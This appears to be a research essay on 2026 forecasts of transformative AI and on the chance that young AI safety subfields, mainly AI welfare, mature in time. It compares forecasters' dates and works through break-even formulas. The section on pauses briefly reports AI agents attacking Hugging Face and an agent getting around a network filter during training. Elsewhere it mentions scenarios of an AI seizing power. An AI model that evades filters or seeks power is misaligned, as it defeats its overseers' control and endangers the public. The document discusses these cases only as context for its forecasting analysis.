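A company's adoption of an idea shows only that the company found it acceptable, and the idea may still be wrong. A welfare assessment costs little and can improve a company's reputation even if it measures the wrong thing. Adopting a procedure that delays a valuable model is better evidence that the company takes the idea seriously, but serious and expensive work can also be wrong, as the Nimrod's safety case was. Early use still helps researchers find mistakes if companies publish enough for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz could question Anthropic's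 welfare tests only because the company had released the results.

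## How much time the forecasts leave

If Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 is right, a subfield founded in January 2025 that needs eight years to mature has a 37 per cent chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives. Under Toby Ord's forecast from spring 2026, the chance is about 72 per cent. Both figures may already be too high, because in November 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates much earlier. Under the new dates, even a subfield that needs four years could mature too late.

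### The forecasts side by side

Forecasters rarely predict the same event, so their dates aren't directly comparable. The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones. An early one is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 the project moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A later milestone is the expert-level AI for which Kokotajlo's median was 2030 at the start of the year.

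In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had become slightly shorter. Halstead gave the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. Their model had produced 70 and nearly 90 per cent, which he thought too confident. Earlier updates had left unclear how fast companies were assumed to go, but the AI Futures Project's dates now assume that they go as fast as the technology allows, so any deliberate slowdown would push the real dates back.

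On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent.

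The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gets much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, the panel was asked between 20 April and 11 May when AI would beat a top-tenth expert at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The experts' median answer was 2050. However, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent.

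On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the community gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to a list jdinkla compiled from February 2026 data. These dates, too, depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

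In July, Ord told Wiblin that his median for civilisational change was still 2038. He compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company. Gaining that experience could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Two people who agree on when companies will build such a system could therefore disagree by years on when it will change the world.

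| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Not given in the update |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Not given in the update |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
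| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 35–65% chance of the later white-collar milestone before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, on a demanding definition | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| Ord | March and July 2026 | AI able to take over the world and doubling the pace of science | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |

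### What moved the dates in 2026

METR's measurements of task length were the main influence on the forecasts in April. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80 per cent of the time on a stricter version. The AI Futures Project had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After seeing results for newer models, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

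Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years at 80 per cent reliability to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is about 1.6 doublings longer than one year, so at four months per doubling this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a forecast that requires a one-year horizon extends the trend far beyond what METR can currently measure.

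In August the project tried a simpler measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumed that the extra speed, meaning the factor minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that the factor was already 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The time remaining is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

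which leads to about May 2028. The answer is less sensitive to the starting point than one might expect. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the result by about a year, and starting from 1.04 delays it by nearly two.

A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the August update says they may have favoured values that fitted what they already believed.

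The November forecasts depend mostly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came from eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the benchmark index behind this result rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

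Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4 per cent. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

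The report gives limited support for such a large revision. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

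Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores understated what its models could do, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. The acceleration is also hard to see in released models, which alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR, with low confidence, saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following year.

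### How much to trust the new dates

Several prominent people also shortened their forecasts that autumn. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, said in an interview that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about a third, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」*.

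These forecasts are not independent, since Christiano also relied on METR's report. Company leaders have products to promote, and Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small circle and says most people, even in AI safety, expect extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

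The recent record favours people with short timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but allowing six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have produced fairly good forecasts.

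That is a reason to doubt the expert panel's date of 2050, but it doesn't show how inaccurate the date is. Nobody has tested Todd's rule over longer periods either. Applying it to Hassabis's two or three years would give a date anywhere from 2028 to 2035, and a founder couldn't use a range that wide to judge whether an eight-year project is feasible.

The forecasts have also been unstable. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. The AI Futures Project had warned in January, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that it could not confidently predict a specific year. A founder who had adopted the August forecast as a firm deadline would have had to abandon it by mid-November. It seems safer to check a plan against several forecasts than to rely on the most recent one.

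### The chance that a subfield finishes first

Suppose a subfield begins at time t₀ and needs D years to mature. If F(t) is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by time t, then

chance of finishing first = 1 − F(t₀ + D)

In *Broad timelines*, Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. It gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival before January 2029, 35 per cent in the following four years, 13 per cent in the four after that, and 24 per cent later. The cumulative probability F is therefore 28 per cent by January 2029, 63 per cent by January 2033 and 76 per cent by January 2037. A subfield that began in January 2025 and needs 4, 8 or 12 years matures on one of those dates, so its chance of doing so before arrival is 72, 37 or 24 per cent.

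Ord published fewer points from his own distribution, so the values between them have to be estimated. He gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival within three years of March 2026, about 20 per cent within five, and 50 per cent by 2038. Drawing straight lines between these points puts F at about 28 per cent for January 2033 and 45 per cent for January 2037.

Earlier AI safety subfields took a median of about five years to reach first use, and the technology fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied took a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining. For a subfield founded in January 2025, those periods end in January 2030 and January 2043. Kokotajlo's median falls within 2030, so his forecast gives the subfield a 50 to 72 per cent chance of having five years. Its chance of having 18 years must lie between the 24 per cent that remains in 2037 and the 10 per cent shortly after 2050. Ord's chance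 for 2043 is harder to estimate because he gives no figures between 2038 and the end of his 100-year interval, but reasonable curves through those points give about 40 per cent.

| Years needed | Ready in January | Chance on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast | Chance on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2029 | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 2030 | Nearly 60% | 86% |
| 8 | 2033 | 37% | 72% |
| 12 | 2037 | 24% | 55% |
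| 18 | 2043 | About 17% | About 40% |

The other forecasts give an even wider range. On the Metaculus figures, a subfield that needs four years to mature has about a 75 per cent chance of doing so before AGI arrives, and one that needs eight years has about a 50 per cent chance. On the expert panel's figures, even a subfield that needs 18 years has a better than 60 per cent chance, because it would mature in 2043, before the panel's median date for AGI, and there is also a one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

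The November forecast leaves much less time. If AI that can do all white-collar work has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, a subfield founded in January 2025 has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of having three years to mature before then, and a lower chance of having four. Even Kokotajlo's view, as Ord described it in July, would reduce the 17 per cent in the table to below 10 per cent.

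Subfields such as AI welfare and AI-enabled coups have already reached first use, however, so the table is more relevant to whether they will have time for slower achievements, such as a validated test of AI consciousness or a community that no longer depends on its founders. A new subfield started in January 2027 would have two years less than the table assumes. An eight-year project started then would be ready in 2035, and its chance of being ready in time would fall from 37 to about 30 per cent on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, and from 72 to about 64 per cent on Ord's.

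### What the calculation assumes

The two columns forecast different events. Kokotajlo's milestone is an AI system, while Ord's is closer to a change in the world. If the world took two years to change after the system arrived, a subfield that takes eight years to mature would be in time as long as the system arrived at least six years after the subfield's founding. On Kokotajlo's figures, its chance of maturing in time would rise from 37 per cent to just under 50. The extra two years would help someone studying how people lose influence over an economy, but they would help much less with preventing a coup, since the plotters might need only the system.

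The early forecasts also need correcting because most of 2026 has passed without transformative AI. Kokotajlo's distribution gave at most a 10 per cent chance of arrival by the end of the year, so the largest possible correction is to divide the table's figures by 0.9. This raises 72 per cent to 80, 37 to 41 and 24 to 27. Evidence from during the year lowers the figures, and for Kokotajlo this effect is several times larger than the correction.

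Assuming a fixed duration is another simplification. If a subfield is equally likely to need 4 or 12 years, it needs 8 on average, but on Kokotajlo's figures its chance of maturing in time is the average of 72 and 24 per cent, or 48 per cent. That is 11 points higher than if it needed exactly 8 years. Uncertainty about the duration slightly improves the odds when the deadline is probably close, because needing 4 years instead of 8 raises the chance by more than needing 12 lowers it. On Ord's figures, this uncertainty makes almost no difference.

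The formula also assumes that the time a field needs to mature is independent of the time until AI arrives. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because several things affect both.

### Pauses, and fields that speed up

A deliberate slowdown would give every subfield more time, and companies made several small ones in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got around a network filter during a training run. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

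None of these pauses lasted long enough to change the table. Kokotajlo's figures fall by about nine percentage points a year between 2029 and 2033, so a month's delay to the whole industry would change them by less than one point. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI had published safety documentation for a newer Astra model by 17 November. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace also covers the months when Anthropic was pausing some of its work.

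A two-year delay would matter far more. On Kokotajlo's early forecast, it would raise the chance that a subfield has time to mature from 37 per cent to just under 50 if it needs eight years, and from 72 to about 90 if it needs four. In September Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If short forecasts lead governments to reach such an agreement, it will help to make those forecasts too early, and young subfields will have more time than the table shows.

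Short forecasts could also help the subfields mature faster by attracting money and people, as ChatGPT did for AI governance and Shor's algorithm did for quantum computing. If advanced AI arrives early, it will probably be because AI systems have become good at research, and those systems could do part of a subfield's work.

The benefit of speeding up a subfield depends on how long it would otherwise have taken. On Kokotajlo's early figures, cutting a 12-year field to eight years adds 13 percentage points to its chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives, while cutting an eight-year field to four adds 35 points. On Ord's figures, either cut adds about 17 or 18 points. So if advanced AI is likely to come soon, extra money improves the odds most for work that was already fairly close to finishing.

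Attention may not reach everyone a subfield needs, though. In a discussion of the August update, one commenter argued that governments and AI company employees had taken the Hugging Face attack seriously, while most of the public had not heard of it or had dismissed it as hype. Kokotajlo's team thought public interest was rising, but the survey they used to track it showed no progress. If the commenter is right, a subfield that needs only a company's cooperation, such as AI welfare, could move much faster. Gradual disempowerment would gain less, because its remedies ultimately depend on voters.

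Alarm about short timelines can also draw money away from new subfields. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has more reason to spend the next year campaigning for a pause or securing existing models than to fund a doctorate that ends in 2031. Extra money also does little to speed up research steps that must be done in sequence, or to relieve a shortage of supervisors. Alarm is therefore most likely to speed up subfields that already have a framework, a few experienced people and a project that newcomers can join immediately.

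## Which early work is still worth doing in a window of a few years

If only a few years remain, a young subfield should mostly choose work that someone can use soon or that cannot be done later. For AI welfare, that means stating the problem clearly, recording facts that will soon disappear, giving companies a first policy or test, and having legal text and a few specialists ready. Doctoral programmes and academic centres are harder to justify, but they do not need an enormous advantage to be worthwhile.

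### Three tests for early work

Whether early work is still worth doing depends partly on how soon it pays off. Delaney thinks that policy work inside AI companies can matter even on very short timelines, and US government policy on almost any timeline, while growing the safety community suits medium to long ones. It also depends on how much of the work's value survives if transformative AI arrives first. Nesov argued that an unfinished agenda can keep some value because AIs that do research can continue it. But people have little reason to do the work now if later AI systems could do it just as well and nobody needs the result before then.

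AI welfare is a hard case for this last test. In *Is AI welfare work puntable?* (April 2026), Delaney considers leaving the subject until AI systems surpass people at philosophy and neuroscience. Such systems might do millions of years of human research in a few months or years, and they would have more kinds of AI to interview and test. He finds this plan fairly compelling but sees two ways it could fail. An AI or a small group might seize power and lock in its values before anyone has done the research. Or power might stay divided, with different groups settling space at different times and keeping whatever views about digital minds they started with. He thinks both are likely enough that the prospect of better research later makes early work only a few times less valuable, not ten or a hundred times less.

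Delaney also gives a reason to doubt his own conclusion. Suppose a future that follows careful reflection is worth 100 and the others are worth 5. Making the good future one percentage point more likely gains 0.95, while making a bad one 1 per cent better gains only 0.05. On those figures, people should work on reaching the good future rather than improving the others. Delaney answers that a future in which people spread through space without sound rules for AI welfare could be worth much less than nothing, so preventing it might gain far more than 0.05.

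A commenter on the post doubted that superintelligence would settle the question, because it would still have to choose between theories of consciousness and of moral status, and people who reasonably disagreed with its choice would just have one more well-argued opinion to weigh. If the commenter is right, later AI can replace early work on facts more fully than early work on values.

### The tests applied to AI welfare

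Eleos AI's *Research priorities for AI welfare* lists practical measures to protect AI systems, cooperation between people and AI, preparing to use AI for the research, standard welfare tests, and credible communication. Delaney would put strategy, policy and building alliances first and leave most of the hard technical and philosophical work for later. Caviola (2026) starts *Open strategic questions for digital minds* by asking what is good to do now whether or not AI systems turn out to have feelings.

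The table sorts six kinds of work by the three tests. The entries are rough judgements.

| Kind of work | Soonest use | What remains if AI arrives first | Could later AI do it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem and its failure cases | Months | Most of it | Partly, though people need it to direct the AI |
| Recording baselines | Often years | Nearly all of it | No |
| A first policy or test in a laboratory | 6 to 12 months | Whatever later models inherit | It could write a better test, but not set an early precedent |
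| Drafting law | One legislative session, if a bill is pending | Whatever has passed | Yes, if the vote comes late enough |
| Specialists near decisions | About a year | Their judgement, while they keep their posts | Partly |
| Doctoral programmes, journals and centres | 5 to 10 years | Unfinished research and a few trained people | Much of the research |

**Defining the problem.** *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems might matter morally because they are conscious or because they are "robustly agentic" (roughly, able to pursue goals through planning and reasoning). A researcher who finds no sign of consciousness in a model can therefore still look for robust agency.

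A good definition also needs concrete failure cases. Caviola warns of serious long-term risks both from overlooking minds that matter and from seeing them where there are none, and he offers several cases that do not depend on any particular model. If a digital mind wants to run its own life, refusing would be a form of slavery, but granting that right to huge numbers of AI systems could leave people without power. The right to own property or sign contracts would not protect a digital mind that can suffer but cannot act for itself. A subfield can write down such cases in weeks, and whoever directs AI researchers in 2030 could still use them.

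Baselines are worth recording early because they can quickly become hard to measure, as METR (2026) found. Using data from early 2025, METR had found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI. It began a new experiment that August, again choosing at random which tasks allowed AI, but by then many programmers did not want to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

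This is the main reason METR thinks the speed-ups it measured were too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Even so, within a year the comparison had become much harder to make.

AI welfare researchers also need to record public opinion as it forms, because no later AI could survey the public of 2026. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin cite a 2021 survey in which only about a third of American adults accepted, or leaned towards, making sentient AI systems legal persons whose interests the law protects. In a 2023 survey, 57.4 per cent supported welfare standards for such systems. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but a team that repeated one of them every year could tell whether a new law or a new model had changed people's minds. Models are easier to preserve, because a company that keeps a model's weights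 can test it again in 2035. Records of how people used a model and what its developers believed about it are most at risk.

**A first policy or test.** When Eleos wrote its priorities, it knew of nothing close to a standard welfare test and thought the best available methods were too laborious for companies to use. It suggested starting by testing whether a model's preferences are consistent, which it considered some of the easiest useful work in the subfield. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare* adds the question of whether researchers can use interpretability to check models' self-reports.

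Delaney makes an exception for this narrow kind of technical work. If people knew which of an AI's preferences were easy to satisfy, they could give it less reason to rebel, so the work would help safety even if the AI felt nothing. Eleos's other idea for a quick start seems weaker. It would assemble a benchmark from existing tests of planning and situational awareness, but those tests also measure ability, so a more capable model could score higher without being any more likely to have feelings.

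A company's policy can also outlast the model it was written for. Delaney points to model specifications, the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave. If AI systems help write the specifications of their successors, early ideas about welfare could be passed on. He also thinks companies are fairly receptive now, and that protecting AI systems could cost them more once those systems bring in more revenue.

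**Drafting law.** Caviola thinks that a short window may leave no time to build a legal framework, which usually takes years or decades, and that technical design then becomes more important. Delaney favours legal and policy work but wants it limited to small, sensible steps, such as letting AI systems leave conversations. Their views overlap, because that step is also a design choice a company can make by itself. A subfield with three years left cannot write a whole body of law on digital minds, but it can draft a paragraph for a bill that is already before a legislature, as bioethicists had principles ready when Congress wanted them. Drafting it early is worthwhile even though a later AI could do it in seconds, because the vote may take place before then.

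**Placing specialists near decisions** is still worth doing, because a specialist in the right post can respond to events that no written policy foresaw. Kyle Fish was already at Anthropic when the report he co-wrote came out, and the company acted on it within months. The right posts may change, since Caviola expects government officials to become as important as companies if governments take a more direct part in AI development. Delaney suggests aiming recruitment at people in the AI industry and in politics, because recruiting more widely could backfire. He estimates that AI welfare receives 50 to 100 times less money than AI safety, so modest grants could make a large difference, but suitable people are scarcer than money.

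Short programmes can supply a few researchers. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher of mind at Eleos, offers one to two hours of individual mentoring a week to people working on topics such as introspection in language models, according to his MATS page. A trained psychologist or programmer could start useful work this way long before a new doctoral student graduates.

Doctoral programmes, journals and centres do worst on all three tests. An American doctorate begun in 2027 would probably end in 2032 or 2033, and a new centre has to raise money and hire staff before it can admit anyone. Much of the research would be the hard philosophy that Delaney expects AI systems to do better. Outreach to students is similar, and Forethought considers it much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027 than if it is automated in 2035 or 2045.

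Academic institutions can still give a subject credibility that AI research cannot easily replace. Delaney thinks a field's first researchers have an unusually large influence on its methods and reputation. He quotes Robert Long, who worries that people will associate AI welfare with wild speculation. A funder could help the subject gain some credibility sooner by paying doctoral students already in philosophy or neuroscience to write one chapter on AI welfare, or by sponsoring a special issue of an established journal. Either could produce peer-reviewed work within a year or two, and little would be lost if the window turned out to be short.

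### How much better a slow project has to be

The first two tests fit into one formula:

expected value = V × [S + s × (1 − S)]

V is the project's value if finished in time, S is the survival probability, and s is the salvage value. To account for the third test, V should include only what the project adds beyond what later AI would provide. A theory of consciousness that an AI could work out in 2031 is worth only what people gain by having it sooner.

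Consider two AI welfare projects that start now and cost the same. One puts a standard test of model preferences into use by January 2029. The other founds a doctoral programme whose graduates are in useful posts by January 2037. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, S is 0.72 for the test and 0.24 for the programme. If neither project is worth anything unfinished, the programme has to be worth 0.72 / 0.24 = 3 times as much as the test to break even. If each keeps 30 per cent of its value, the brackets become

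- test: 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.804
- programme: 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.468

and the programme needs to be worth only about 1.7 times as much.

If we draw straight lines between the points of Ord's forecast in *Broad timelines*, S is about 0.90 in January 2029 and 0.55 in January 2037.

| Forecast | S, January 2029 | S, January 2037 | Break-even multiple, s = 0 | Break-even multiple, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
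| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Ord, spring 2026 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Salvage value helps the slower project more, because that project is more likely to be unfinished when AI arrives. On Kokotajlo's figures, each extra tenth of salvage value adds 0.076 to the programme's bracket and 0.028 to the test's. If the programme kept 63 per cent of its value when unfinished and the test kept none, the two would tie if V were the same for both. The founders of a doctoral programme can raise its salvage value by having students publish each part of their work as they finish it and work at companies or in government before they graduate.

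Shorter forecasts do not necessarily favour the quick project. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier since Kokotajlo made the forecast in the table. If this halves both survival probabilities, to 0.36 and 0.12, the multiple is still 3 with no salvage value, because arrival before 2029 ruins both projects equally. With a salvage value of 0.3, the multiple falls to about 1.4. Both projects are then worth less, and salvage makes up about a third of the test's expected value and more than two thirds of the programme's. For someone with very short timelines, what either project would leave behind if cut short therefore matters more than which one they choose.

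### Disagreements the formula can and cannot settle

Under the formula, disagreement about dates matters less than one might expect. If someone thinks the doctoral programme is worth twice as much as the test and that both have a salvage value of 0.3, they should choose the programme under either forecast. If neither has any salvage value, they should choose the test under Kokotajlo's forecast and the programme under Ord's. For this person, finding out how much value an unfinished programme would retain could be as useful as another argument about timelines.

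The formula does not determine V. Someone who thinks AI welfare will make no progress without academic respect might value the programme at ten times the test, while someone who expects AI to do nearly all the research might value it at half. Each can put their own number into the formula and reach the opinion they already held.

V also doesn't reflect disagreement about leverage, because it gives a project the same value whenever AI arrives. Levin argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen. On the spread of dates he took from Greenblatt, 85 per cent of these decisions' importance falls after 2028 and 40 per cent after 2036. If each project is equally useful for every decision made after it is finished, the programme needs to be worth about 2.1 times as much as the test. Levin then gives work before 2029 three times its normal leverage and work after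 2036 a third. This leaves 56 per cent of the weight after 2028 and 13 per cent after 2036, which raises the multiple to more than 4.

Levin's adjustment thus matters more than the choice between Kokotajlo and Ord. It is also poorly supported, since he adapted it from answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey. Forethought expects work on improving the future to have more leverage if AI arrives late, which would lower the multiple again. AI welfare belongs at least partly in that category, so a funder cannot use the formula to decide which adjustment to apply.

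### When a poor framework becomes fixed

The formula also assumes that V is positive. Rushed work can do harm, especially if it produces a bad rule that is hard to change later. Delaney acknowledges that early norms on AI welfare could be wrong and still last. A high salvage value is therefore not always good, because mistakes can survive as easily as insights.

American state laws on AI personhood show how this can happen. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) looked at laws and bills in nine states and found none with an expiry date or a way to take account of new science. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems nonsentient, defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". That seems to include a complete digital copy of a human brain, which Caviola considers a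 more plausible candidate for having feelings than current AI models.

Such laws may also discourage research that they do not forbid. In 1996 Congress barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. According to The Regulatory Review, funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years, although Congress had not banned it. The comparison is loose, since the state bills do not restrict research funding, but officials who believe the law has settled whether AI has feelings may see no reason to fund more research on it.

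Some early work is much easier to undo than other work, and researchers should have more evidence before they recommend decisions that are harder to reverse. A company can replace a welfare test when it releases its next model. A researcher can correct a bad definition in a new paper, though AI agents that rely heavily on the existing literature could spread the mistake first. Laws are harder to undo, and values trained into AI systems that help to build their successors might be the hardest to remove.

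Caviola looks for actions that would be good if AI systems have feelings, would do no harm if they do not, and are compatible with the welfare of people and animals. A commenter objected that the best action overall will often be bad on some reasonable set of assumptions. Caviola agreed that no action passes perfectly and now uses the test to exclude proposals that look good only on a narrow set of assumptions. Keeping records of model behaviour passes easily, but granting AI systems property rights does not, because it could help them gain power over people.

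Another protection is to make early rules easier to change. The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it. That may be too slow. A law passed in 2026 would come up for renewal in 2036, and Kokotajlo's forecast gives about a three-in-four chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of that year. The Regulatory Review also suggests starting a review when a body such as the US National Academies reports a major change in the science, which could happen sooner if the report came quickly. The United Kingdom has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops. A company could do something similar by reviewing its welfare policy before each major release.

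AI welfare researchers who wait for a better framework risk letting others with a ready draft influence the law first, as has already happened in several states. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood or consciousness in twelve states since 2022, and four states have passed them. Many of the bills share nearly identical text, and they had little input from experts on AI or consciousness and virtually no organised opposition. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all copied a list of 11 kinds of non-person from Utah's law, which puts AI alongside the weather and astronomical objects.

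However, pushing hard for AI rights could make matters worse. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river. Three months later, a state legislator introduced a bill to deny legal status to many kinds of non-human entity, including AI. An early victory for AI rights could provoke a similar reaction. Proposing a review clause is safer, because a legislator can accept it without believing that AI will ever feel anything. The Regulatory Review notes that a law with such a clause would still prevent AI personhood for now, and so would address legislators' fear that companies will blame their software for the harm it causes.
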